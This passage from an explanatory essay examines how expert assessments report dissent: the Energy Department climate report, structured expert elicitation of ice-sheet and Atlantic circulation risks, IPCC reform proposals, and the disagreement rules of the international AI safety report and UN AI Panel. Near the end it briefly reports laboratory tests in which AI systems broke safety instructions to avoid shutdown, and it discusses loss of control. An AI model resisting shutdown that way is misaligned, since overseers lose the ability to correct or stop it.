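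Young refused the injunction that would have stopped the group, and Wright had already dissolved it, contrary to McKitrick's account that the court ordered the group to suspend its work. Curry blamed paperwork errors for the legal trouble, according to E&E News' *Disbanded DOE climate group vows to continue work*. Such errors might explain a missing public notice, but not a panel of five people with similar views.

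The EPA had cited the report 22 times when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding. In the final repeal of February 2026, the agency said in a footnote that it would not rely on the report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". It argued instead that the law gave it no authority over greenhouse gases. E&E News' *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback* suggests that the administration didn't want to risk a court battle over climate science.

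### What a minority report would add

The Energy Department's report gives some idea of the effect minority reports would have at the IPCC. It wasn't strictly a minority report, since its authors had not sat on a panel with the people they disagreed with.

Supporters of dissenting reports published outside the IPCC expect them to show the reasons for dissent. Curry calls the disagreement between the two documents "essential information for policy makers". Pielke, who accepts the IPCC's consensus, argued in 2006 that the IPCC should describe the full range of views, including outliers, because the line between consensus and dissent is ambiguous.

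A minority report should also require dissenters to make testable claims. The five authors made such claims only some of the time. Their sentence about tide gauges was specific enough for critics to check, but they also concluded that the sun's contribution to recent warming "might be underestimated", which almost no evidence could disprove.

One objection to publishing dissent separately is that readers may give a few dissenters the same weight as hundreds of IPCC authors. If 1% of a field's 5,000 experts reject the majority view, that is 50 people, enough to staff ten panels of five. A reader who sees one such panel can't tell whether 1% or 30% of the field agrees with it.

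How a sponsor picks a panel also determines what its agreement is worth. By Bayes' rule, when a panel doubts a claim, a reader should multiply the odds that the claim is false by

P(panel doubts it | claim is false) / P(panel doubts it | claim is true).

Wright chose people who had already expressed their doubts, so a dissenting report was almost certain whether or not those doubts were correct. The report's existence is therefore almost no evidence about the climate, though its arguments may be. The same reasoning applies to the rebuttal, whose 85 scientists volunteered, so the number of signatures on either document is weak evidence.

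The other objection is that interested parties can manufacture dissent, as the tobacco industry did. Dessler calls the report "fossil-fuel propaganda". The emails show officials commissioning science for a decision their administration wanted to make, though they don't show that any company paid for the report.

### Telling useful dissent from harmful dissent

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test in 2015. In their view, dissent from a hypothesis damages science if four conditions all hold:

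- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences
- the dissenting research violates established standards
- it accepts risks to the public in order to avoid risks to producers
- the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The Energy Department's report plausibly meets three of these. Wrongly dismissing the danger would be harmful, and many of the people who would suffer are not the ones who profit from fossil fuels. Requiring a statistically significant trend before accepting that extreme weather is changing also protects producers from unnecessary rules but puts the public at greater risk. The report's authors and critics are arguing about whether it violates scientific standards, so the test can't settle their dispute.

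In their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that no criterion reliably identifies harmful dissent, and that attempts to target it could suppress valuable criticism. They also think many disputes that look scientific are really about values, so silencing dissenters wouldn't resolve them.

Their objection is convincing against using a test to decide who may publish, since the majority would probably apply it. It is weaker against judging claims one at a time, because anyone can check whether a report misquotes a paper without knowing the authors' motives. Biddle and Leuschner's test is also one-sided, because it would rarely catch someone like Hansen, who thinks the IPCC understates the danger. Rules for minority reports would have to treat such dissenters the same as those who think the IPCC overstates it.

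### Rules that could answer the objections

IPCC rules already let a government record a differing view, and a minority report would give scientists something similar. The IPCC could restrict signatures to its own chapter authors and print the number of signatories beside the size of the whole team, to keep a small group from looking like half the field. But whoever chose the authors would then control who could dissent, which McKitrick already complains about. The IPCC could also let reviewers sign if they had raised the same point during the review and failed to persuade the authors. Anyone who claims relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, so this would let in more weak dissent and require strict rules on evidence.

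Dissenters could be required to name the sentence they dispute, cite published research, give their own estimate and state what observation would count against it. The claim about US tide gauges could meet that standard with a little work, but the phrase "might be underestimated" could not. Signatories should also disclose who asked for the text, who paid for it and what instructions they received. In the American case, much of this became public only because two organisations sued.

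The main report should have to answer in print, next to the dissent, and someone independent should check the replies on both sides. Dessler wrote in November 2026 that one of the five had told him a revised report existed, with responses to the criticism. He argues that authors can't judge their own replies, and that the group needs an equivalent of the IPCC's review editors. Curry's quick verdict on a 439-page review supports his argument. Dessler couldn't do the job himself, and dissenters might not trust an editor chosen by the IPCC's Bureau, so both sides would probably need a say in the appointment.

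No rule can stop a government from quoting the dissent and leaving out the reply. But US agencies must respond to significant comments on their proposals, and the EPA said it dropped the report because of those comments.

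## Ways to report the range of expert views

A minority report can explain why a few experts dissent, but it doesn't show what everyone else in the field thinks. Learning that requires asking experts one at a time, which researchers have done for several questions on which the IPCC gives a single range. They have sometimes found much more disagreement than the range suggested.

### Asking experts separately

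*Structured expert judgement* is a formal method of asking experts separately for probabilities and then displaying or combining their answers. Cooke (2007) describes the goal as treating expert judgements "as scientific data", under rules that outsiders can inspect.

The organisers first choose the experts, usually by looking at who has published recently and trying to cover the main schools of thought. They then write questions about quantities that someone could in principle measure, such as how much Greenland's ice will have added to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5°C. Each expert answers with a few quantiles, typically the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, and explains their reasoning. The organisers show the experts' distributions side by side or pool them into one by a stated rule.

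People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the order of the questions matters. In *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007) first asked each expert for the most extreme values they thought possible, then asked them to imagine conditions that might widen the range further. They asked for the best estimate last so that it couldn't act as an anchor.

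CCSP (2008), a draft guide from the US government's climate research programme, says the main advantage of questioning experts separately is that it can bring out extreme views that people might not discuss in a group. The disadvantage is that experts have less chance to correct each other's mistakes, although many studies let them see the other answers before finalising their own.

In an early climate study of this kind, published in 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and asked each for probability distributions for climate sensitivity and other quantities. Fifteen of the distributions for climate sensitivity largely overlapped. The remaining scientist expected only a few tenths of a degree of warming and was unusually sure of it. Morgan and Keith concluded that experts disagreed more than consensus reports often conveyed, but they made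 an exception for climate sensitivity, the best-known of the quantities.

The result also depends heavily on who takes part. The group would have looked close to unanimous on climate sensitivity without the one outlier, and split with five more like him, although nothing about the climate or the field would have changed. Zickfeld and colleagues accept this and warn readers not to treat such a study as a poll. They chose people to represent the range of mainstream opinion, so the number of experts on each side is weak evidence of how common a view is, and even weaker evidence of whether it is right.

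### Twelve views of the Atlantic

In 2004 Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 specialists about the Atlantic overturning circulation. The team had spent two years preparing 60 pages of questions, and most interviews took five to seven hours.

All 12 experts expected the circulation to weaken as greenhouse gases increased, but they disagreed about how much. Their best estimates of the weakening by 2100 if carbon dioxide quadrupled ranged from 10% to 90%, while climate models gave 10% to 50%.

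The team also asked for the chance that by 2100 the circulation would collapse or pass the point where a collapse was unavoidable. One expert didn't answer. Three of the other 11 thought it impossible, however warm it got within the range they considered. The rest gave answers that rose steeply with temperature:

| Warming between 2000 and 2100 | Answers from the 11 experts |
|---|---|
| 2°C | Four gave at least 5% |
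| 4°C | Three gave at least 40% |
| 6°C | Four gave at least 50%, including two who gave 90% |

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report*, also published in 2007, relied on models. It called a slowdown this century "very likely", with an average reduction of 25%. Its summary also called a large abrupt change in the circulation "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 10%. That may be consistent with the interviews, because most of the 11 experts also gave collapse a low probability at 2°C of warming. But the summary didn't show that, at 4°C, some leading specialists thought a collapse impossible while others put the chance near 50% or higher.

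The experts' recorded reasons help to explain the split. On a scale from one to five, they gave climate models an average of 1.2 for how well they predicted changes in ice sheets and glaciers. In a comparison of 11 models with quadrupled carbon dioxide, the circulation did not collapse within 140 years in any of them. But those models left out meltwater from a rapidly shrinking Greenland ice sheet, so an expert who worried about Greenland had good reason to discount them.

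An average would have hidden this split. Even if eight of the experts had answered zero for 4°C, the three high answers would have raised the average to about 11%. A reader of that figure would probably assume that all the experts saw a modest risk.

Keith warned against this kind of averaging in a 1996 article. Experts who disagree may have different theories of how the system works, and a blend of two theories may describe a world that neither side believes in. The share of experts who hold a theory is also not the probability that it is true. Keith preferred to run the policy analysis separately with each expert's numbers and check whether the best decision changed.

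Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if the circulation collapsed. It is worth taking if the probability of collapse is above C/L, which is 5% if the precaution costs a twentieth of the loss. At 4°C of warming, at least three of the experts would favour that precaution and at least three would oppose it, so a government would need to know why they disagree. If the precaution cost almost as much as the loss, nobody on the panel would favour it, and the government could ignore the disagreement.

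Keith's approach also partly answers the objection that politicians will pick whichever number they like. If a minister quoted only one of the experts who thought a collapse impossible, anyone with the full chart could point out that the minister had left out eight others. People can also quote selectively from a single agreed range, as they did with the 59 cm figure for sea-level rise.

These probabilities are much less exact than they look. Two experts gave answers about a collapse that didn't fit well together, and when the team asked one of them to explain, he couldn't reconstruct his thinking. Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, raise a deeper problem, which is that an expert may not have a definite probability to report. They tested this by giving climate scientists a series of choices that depended on climate sensitivity.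 Some scientists chose in ways that no single set of probabilities could explain. If these scientists had to name a 95% value, they would, but it would suggest more knowledge than they have.

### Scoring the experts

The simplest way to combine experts' answers is a *linear pool*:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Here Fᵢ(x) is expert i's probability that the quantity will be x or less, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. With equal weights, this is the average of the experts' probabilities, which the invented port panel could have used.

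Experts read the same papers and use the same models, so their answers aren't independent. A linear pool handles this fairly well because it doesn't become more confident as more experts agree. Ten copies of one expert give the same distribution as one copy. But the pool can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, and if half the panel comes from a single laboratory, that laboratory gets half the weight.

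Cooke's method, which dates from the 1980s, weights each expert's judgements by how well that expert does on *calibration questions*, which are questions from the expert's own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out. One such question in an elicitation on ice sheets was how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost per square metre in 2009/10.

An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares pⱼ and the observed shares sⱼ. With N questions, the score for statistical accuracy is

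C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ))

where χ² has three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were accurate would do at least this badly through bad luck.

With 16 questions, the true answer should fall outside a good expert's 90% range once or twice. If it falls outside six times, three times on each side, and the other ten answers split evenly around the expert's medians, C is about 0.036. With eight misses, again split evenly, C drops to about 0.001.

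The second score, I, measures *informativeness*, or how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. Without it, an expert could score well by giving very wide ranges for everything. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a chosen cutoff. C varies far more between experts than I does, so an expert can't make up for inaccurate ranges by making them narrow. The cutoff also means that experts who want a high weight do best in the long run by stating their true beliefs.

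Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) checked how well such pools predict known quantities. The median of an equally weighted pool improved predictions by 29% over an average of the experts' medians, and the median of a performance-weighted pool improved them by 43%. Cooke invented the performance-weighting method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but the gain from equal weighting shows that much of the benefit comes from pooling whole distributions instead of best guesses. Hanea and Nane call Cooke's method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and a panel with a small budget might reasonably settle for equal weights.

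Another limitation is that the scores only show who can judge the limits of their own knowledge about things glaciologists have already measured. Using the scores for an unprecedented ice-sheet collapse assumes that the same people are better at judging that too, and nobody can test that assumption in time to be useful.

### Pooling the ice-sheet experts

The ice sheets were the missing part of the IPCC's 2007 sea-level estimate. In early 2018, 22 specialists took part in two workshops, one in Washington and one near London. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues say they looked for people with recent publications and a balance of age, gender and specialism, and avoided inviting several people from the same research group. Nine other invitees were unable or unwilling to attend.

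The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% values for snowfall, meltwater runoff and ice discharge in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, for four dates and two levels of warming. They also judged whether extremes would occur together. For example, they estimated the chance that runoff would exceed its 95% value if Greenland's ice discharge exceeded its own. That chance would be 5% if the two were unrelated. Many of the same conditions could cause both, so the true chance may be much higher, and ignoring this would make the upper tail too thin. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

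The pooled estimate for 5°C of warming was that the ice sheets would add 51 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. For 2°C, the figures were 26 cm and 81 cm. The 95th percentile for total sea-level rise in the warmer case was above 2 m. Bamber and colleagues found that experts had become less certain since the Fifth Assessment, because newer research had identified additional processes that could speed up or slow ice loss.

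The weights had a large effect. The organisers excluded two experts who had misunderstood the questions. Of the other 20, 12 scored below the 0.01 cutoff for statistical accuracy and got no weight, and two others got 58% of the total. This pass rate was good by the standards of such studies, which suggests that most specialists give ranges that are too narrow. A chart of each expert's range would have the same flaw, even if it showed their disagreements accurately.

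The 12 experts with no weight also gave higher estimates on average. For 5°C of warming, an equally weighted pool of all 20 gives a mean contribution of 86 cm by 2100, before a small adjustment for ice loss already under way. An equally weighted pool of the eight who passed gives 63 cm, so the other 12 must have expected about a metre on average. Cooke's weights reduced the mean only slightly further, to 59 cm, so excluding experts affected the mean far more than the exact weights of those who remained. The exclusion removed a bias if poor calibration is a sign of poor judgement about the future, but otherwise it discarded a warning from more than half the panel.

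Choosing different experts seems to have mattered less. When the organisers analysed the two workshops separately, the medians for 5°C of warming were 44 cm and 42 cm. The 95% values were further apart, at 166 cm for the American panel and 198 cm for the European one. The similar medians are encouraging, although the same team ran both workshops and wrote the questions.

The upper tail also depends on what shape analysts fit to the experts' quantiles, since three quantiles don't determine a whole distribution. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* compares several shapes for a set of expert judgements about Antarctica and finds that the resulting projections differ considerably, especially in the tails. An elicitation can therefore give a number for the upper tail, but that number partly reflects the analysts' choice.

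The IPCC's Sixth Assessment used the 2018 elicitation but kept it out of its main "likely" ranges. Instead, it used the results, together with those of a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, for projections that include processes in which it had low confidence. For very high emissions, *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*, which compares these projections with past sea levels, gives a rise of 1.61 m at the 83rd percentile, the usual top of a "likely" range. The top of the main "likely" range was 1.01 m.

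The experts' answers helped quantify the high-end storyline that the 2007 report had lacked. But the IPCC used them to fill a gap in the models, and people who read the summary saw a curve without the range of expert views behind it. Readers couldn't tell that most of the specialists had received no weight, or that those specialists expected more ice loss than the rest.

### What reformers asked of the IPCC

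After the mistake about Himalayan glaciers, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for its review. The council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) traces how the mistake survived expert review. One reviewer had pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The IPCC authors noted that they couldn't get hold of the papers, and the review editors didn't make them follow up.

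The InterAcademy Council recommended that lead authors explicitly document that they had considered the full range of thoughtful scientific views, and that review editors make sure the report reflected genuine controversies. The Pembina Institute's *External review affirms quality of UN-backed climate research, suggests changes* quotes the Council's finding that chapters didn't always cite alternative views "if the Lead Authors do not agree with them". It also quotes the Council's remark that such views need not receive equal weight or even a full description. The Council also advised the IPCC to use formal elicitation for key results where practical.

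In October 2010 the IPCC endorsed the recommendation on alternative views, but considered that its rules already required authors to represent them, and urged everyone to follow those rules. Its new guidance note on uncertainty allowed authors to base probabilities on elicited expert views. The note also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so it suggested that each author write down a personal assessment before the discussion starts. This is a simple form of elicitation, but the note didn't ask authors to publish these assessments, so readers still see only what the group agreed afterwards.

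Robert Socolow, a Princeton engineer who advised American policymakers, wanted the IPCC to publish such differences. His 2011 paper, *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*, starts with the 2007 report's "likely" range for climate sensitivity, 2°C to 4.5°C. If "likely" means 66% and the remaining probability is split evenly above and below the range, there is a 17% chance that the true value is above 4.5°C, about the same as the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. But the IPCC wrote only that such values "cannot be excluded", which to Socolow sounded like a lawyer's phrase for a risk that nobody takes seriously.

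Socolow asked Martin Manning, who had helped lead the physical science report, where the phrase "cannot be excluded" came from. Manning replied that there had been "a bit of a split between different experts". Some authors thought a value above 4.5°C very unlikely, while others thought nobody could determine the probability. Both groups could accept the phrase. This is the clearest documented case of an IPCC team concealing a disagreement about probabilities with compromise wording.

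Socolow proposed that the authors write that some of them put the probability at 17% and others at 5%, and explain why. To show that such camps existed in the literature too, he examined 11 published distributions for climate sensitivity. Four gave a probability between 22% and 28% for values above 4.5°C, five gave between 3% and 9%, and the other two gave 14% and 48%. The average of all 11 must be between 15% and 20%, close to the 17% that the authors had avoided printing, but none of the 11 gives a probability in that range. The camps may be less distinct than they look, because three research teams supplied two distributions each.

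Interviews published in 2010 by Zickfeld, Morgan and others suggest that the higher camp was large. Ten of the 14 climate scientists interviewed put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C at more than 17%. The IPCC later lowered the top of its "likely" range, to 4°C in 2021. Reporting both camps in 2007 would have prepared readers for a revision in either direction.

Calibrated language can hide disagreement even when authors use it correctly, as another of Socolow's examples shows. One paediatrician thinks a girl has a 93% chance of growing past a certain height, and another puts it at 81%. Both can sign a statement that this is "likely", but Socolow would report that one considers it "very likely" and the other only "likely".

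Socolow distinguishes *synthesis* from consensus. A synthesis includes what everyone accepts and the important disagreements that remain after discussion. IPCC rules already describe the lead authors' job as synthesis, so chapter authors could adopt the proposal without a rule change. Reporting disagreement would be harder in the summary, which governments approve line by line. If a sentence gave the estimates of two camps, a government that disliked the higher one could ask to delete it or move it to a footnote.

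In 2019 Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes, Dale Jamieson and four colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *Discerning Experts*, a book about how scientists had assessed acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They recommended that assessments stop treating consensus as a goal. Reports should note when experts agree and otherwise set out the disagreement and the reasons for it, without anyone pressing the experts to agree. The book also encourages scientists to experiment with other ways of expressing group judgements.

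Dropping the goal of consensus is good advice, but it isn't enough by itself. The scientists who assessed sea level in 2007 had already admitted that they had no consensus on the fast ice processes, but they lacked an accepted format for publishing numbers on which they disagreed.

### Four formats compared

Elicitation is one such format, but it takes a lot of time and usually involves only a dozen or two experts. An anonymous survey can reach many more. In 2014 Benjamin Horton, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues published a survey of 90 of the researchers who had recently published most on sea level. For a scenario with very high emissions, their typical "likely" range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.7 to 1.2 m, compared with the 0.52 to 0.98 m the IPCC had just given. This is some of the best evidence that an IPCC range was lower than specialists expected. It isn't conclusive, because people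 who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it, and nobody scored the respondents on questions with known answers.

Experts could also attach their names to their estimates, as governments do in footnotes and dissenting scientists would in a minority report. Readers could then look up who had funded an expert and how accurate the expert's earlier predictions were. But a scientist who fears a reputation for alarmism, or for scepticism, might give a safer number in public. Zickfeld and Bamber both compromised by publishing the list of participants but identifying the answers only by number.

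A storyline, like the one in the Sixth Assessment, doesn't show which experts hold which view. Socolow suggested a museum exhibit of two worlds with the same amount of greenhouse gas in the air, one where the climate response was mild and one where it was severe. Such an exhibit might help a minister understand what is at stake, but it wouldn't help much in deciding how much to spend on preventing the severe outcome, because that depends on how likely the outcome is.

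| Format | What readers learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Each expert's probabilities and reasons | How common each view is in the field |
| Anonymous survey | Roughly how common each view is among those who answer | Usually the detailed reasons |
| Named positions | Who holds each view, and their record and interests | Views that people won't defend in public |
| Storyline | How an extreme outcome could happen | How likely it is, and how many experts expect it |

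The IPCC could combine some of these with little extra effort. Its guidance already suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them. If 15 authors each gave three quantiles for five important quantities, the chapter could print all 225 numbers in a one-page table, without names, next to the agreed ranges. Collecting the numbers again after the discussion would show whether the authors had persuaded each other or only agreed on a sentence. Governments could not bargain over the table, because it would be in a chapter and not in the summary.

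## How international AI assessments handle disagreement

Two international bodies now assess AI for governments, and experts control the final text in both. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel, so he has a good deal of influence over how both treat dissent.

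The IPCC has been both a model and a warning for international AI assessments. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, describes the Safety Report as inspired by the IPCC. When the UN AI Panel launched its first report in July 2026, a journalist asked whether it could achieve much without making recommendations, since the IPCC had long described the science to little effect. According to the automatic record in UN Transcripts, Bengio answered that truth gets distorted when it mixes with what people want, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen this happen had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

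### The chair has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the Safety Report's rules. The chair appoints the writers and decides the scope and final wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the nominees, and if they can't, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix.

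An objector can therefore have an objection noted but can't delay the text. This is formally similar to the IPCC's clause on differing views, but IPCC delegates keep negotiating to avoid using that clause, while the Safety Report's chair can end the argument.

Another rule covers disagreement among scientists in general. Reports should "clearly state where expert consensus exists" and acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". This is close to what Oppenheimer, Oreskes and Jamieson recommended in *Discerning Experts*. The rule doesn't require reports to state how many experts hold each view or what probabilities they would give.

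Only members of the advisory panel can have a differing view noted, even though the scientists who draft the report probably know best where the evidence is weak. More than half of the first edition's 75 contributors probably lacked this right.

### One dissenter among 32 nominees

The interim report, which the UK government published in May 2024, has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee.

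Seoighe's first objection was that the report's general tone was excessively negative. The report mentioned that the future of AI isn't predetermined, but Seoighe thought its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. The second entry contained requests for later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to say more about human rights assessments before companies build and release AI systems. It described the absence of these assessments as a significant omission.

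These notes tell readers more than Austria's 2007 footnote on nuclear power, which gave no reason. But neither note disputes a particular finding, so readers can't check a specific sentence to see who is right, as they could with Tuvalu's footnote on forest projects. The complaint about tone is also the opposite of the usual charge against the IPCC. At an IPCC session, a delegate with that complaint would have had to propose milder wording sentence by sentence, and might have won some of those changes.

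The single dissent among the 32 nominees understates how much the experts disagreed. In the conclusion, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and how to reduce the risks. They also wrote that experts had no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur. Those outcomes included large-scale unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Like the IPCC's 2007 admission about the fast ice processes, these statements were frank but gave readers no figures for what each side believed.

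The full report followed in January 2025, with 96 experts by Mila's count. It described three positions on loss of control in the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This is an improvement, since readers can see separate camps and not just general uncertainty, but they still can't tell how large each camp is.

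The rule on noting differing views applied only to these first two publications. The UK government wanted the procedures reviewed and updated before any further reports, so nominees did not automatically keep that right for the 2026 edition.

The United States did not back the 2026 report. When a country withholds its support, readers learn even less than they did from Austria's footnote, because they don't know which sentence, if any, the country objects to. It might dispute the evidence, dislike the policies that other governments could base on the report, or dislike international reports in general.

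### Governments appoint the UN panel but don't edit its reports

The United States has objected more explicitly to the UN AI Panel. In February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate expressed a "strong objection" to the Panel's establishment and called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

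Yet the Assembly had created the Panel by consensus less than six months earlier. The United States had let the resolution pass and then objected to the Panel, so this was another procedural consensus that didn't reflect shared beliefs. Two Americans sit on the Panel despite that objection, because members serve in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's founding resolution, provides for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when the Panel sees a need. Military uses of AI are outside the Panel's scope. The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the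 United Nations' *FAQ*, which also states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

The resolution contains nothing about consensus, voting or dissent. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text because they couldn't agree on detailed principles. His bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence.

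Earlier drafts of the UN resolution had more detail. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a May 2025 version in which a "Plenary on AI" would have elected half of the committee that appointed the panel's members. A June version, summarized in CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, was less specific, and the final resolution has no such body. As Oweke notes, a plenary of governments decides the IPCC's rules of procedure, whereas the UN AI Panel has to write its own. On the day of the vote, the British delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would handle disagreement and to publish what they decided.

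### What "broad consensus" covers

The members had little time. They took office in February, met in person in Madrid in April and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, said they wrote it in about a month and a half.

Bengio described the Panel's process to the General Assembly in June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Seven working groups each covered a subject, such as economics or security. Any member could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts. The whole Panel met every week, and a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions. This openness should have made it hard to include a claim without sceptical colleagues noticing. But Bengio did not mention a vote or a rule for ending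 disputes.

In its disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It then calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

The disclaimer is useful because it helps keep readers from assuming that each member believes everything in the text. IPCC summaries carry no such disclaimer. But the disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so readers can't tell whether a member doubts a minor claim about crop forecasts or rejects the central warning about AI risk.

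At the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". Taken literally, this conflicts with the disclaimer, which would be unnecessary if everyone accepted the full text.

A report limited to findings that every member accepts could be much shorter than one based on broad consensus. Suppose there are 100 possible findings and 40 members, and each member has a 95% chance of accepting any given finding, independently of the other members. The chance that all 40 accept it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so a unanimous report would keep about 13 findings. A broad-consensus report could keep all 100, because each would have about 38 supporters. In practice, objections would cluster on a few controversial findings, so many more than 13 would remain. But readers still need to know which standard the Panel used to judge how much it left out.

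Ressa told the Assembly that governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because scientists build "toward the center" when 40 of them have to agree. She said the most contested findings need the most evidence and the most negotiation.

This is a participant's account of the mechanism critics have long suspected at the IPCC. But members may also contest optimistic claims, and Ressa had a reason to present the report as an understatement because she was urging governments to act. Estimates that members wrote down before negotiating would show whether she is right, but the report doesn't include any.

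The co-chairs could say more elsewhere. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. In the milder agreed text, the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* also links to a separate message from the two co-chairs. The other 38 members could give interviews, but unlike Ireland's nominee in 2024, a member who thought the report too gloomy had no space in it to say so.

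### Jobs and loss of control

The Panel was fairly open about the disagreement over AI's effect on jobs. It cited an American study in which employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, alongside Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. In its chapter on evidence gaps, the Panel concluded that current research doesn't allow a clear conclusion about AI's effect on the labour market.

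The Panel is less careful about why the results differ. In an earlier chapter it treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only young workers, and the Panel doesn't give the ages of the workers in the Danish one. If a tenth of the workers in exposed jobs were aged 22 to 25, a 15% fall in their employment would reduce total employment in those jobs by only 1.5%. So part of the contrast could come from who was counted rather than from institutions.

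The Panel also reports that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy span an order of magnitude. In a footnote, it cites a large survey in which experts disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how far AI would advance. At the launch, Bengio gave journalists nearly the opposite explanation, saying that economists typically reach different conclusions because they picture AI's future progress differently.

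Bengio was answering a question off the cuff and may have had other economists in mind. But which explanation is right matters to a government deciding what research to fund. Better forecasts of AI's capabilities would settle much of the dispute if Bengio is right, but very little if the footnote is, in which case studies of hiring and wages would be more useful.

The Panel doesn't mention disagreement about loss of control. It states that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as they become more able to act on their own, and that current oversight can't manage this risk adequately. Two years earlier, the interim Safety Report had found no consensus on how likely loss of control was. Experts may have moved closer together since then. The Panel cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such evidence could have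 persuaded doubters, but the Panel doesn't claim that it did.

Two experts who disagree strongly could both sign that sentence. One might think the risk is growing from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and the other from 5% to 30%. "Grows significantly" is true in either case. IPCC authors were able to agree in much the same way when they wrote that high values of climate sensitivity "cannot be excluded".

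The Panel's treatment of future progress has a similar gap. Bengio told journalists that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he knew of no evidence for this, while others expect rapid growth to continue. He said the report "really hammers" this uncertainty. The plateau view may well be wrong, but the Panel's list of possible trajectories omits it. The list leads from today's early agents to self-improving ones and an "exponential acceleration of the technology".

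### Did the Panel smooth over its differences?

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden accused the Panel of hiding its disagreements. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had presented a "smoothed broad consensus". They argued that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that this disagreement is not "a defect to be managed away". Virginia Dignum was not opposed to the whole idea of the Panel, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

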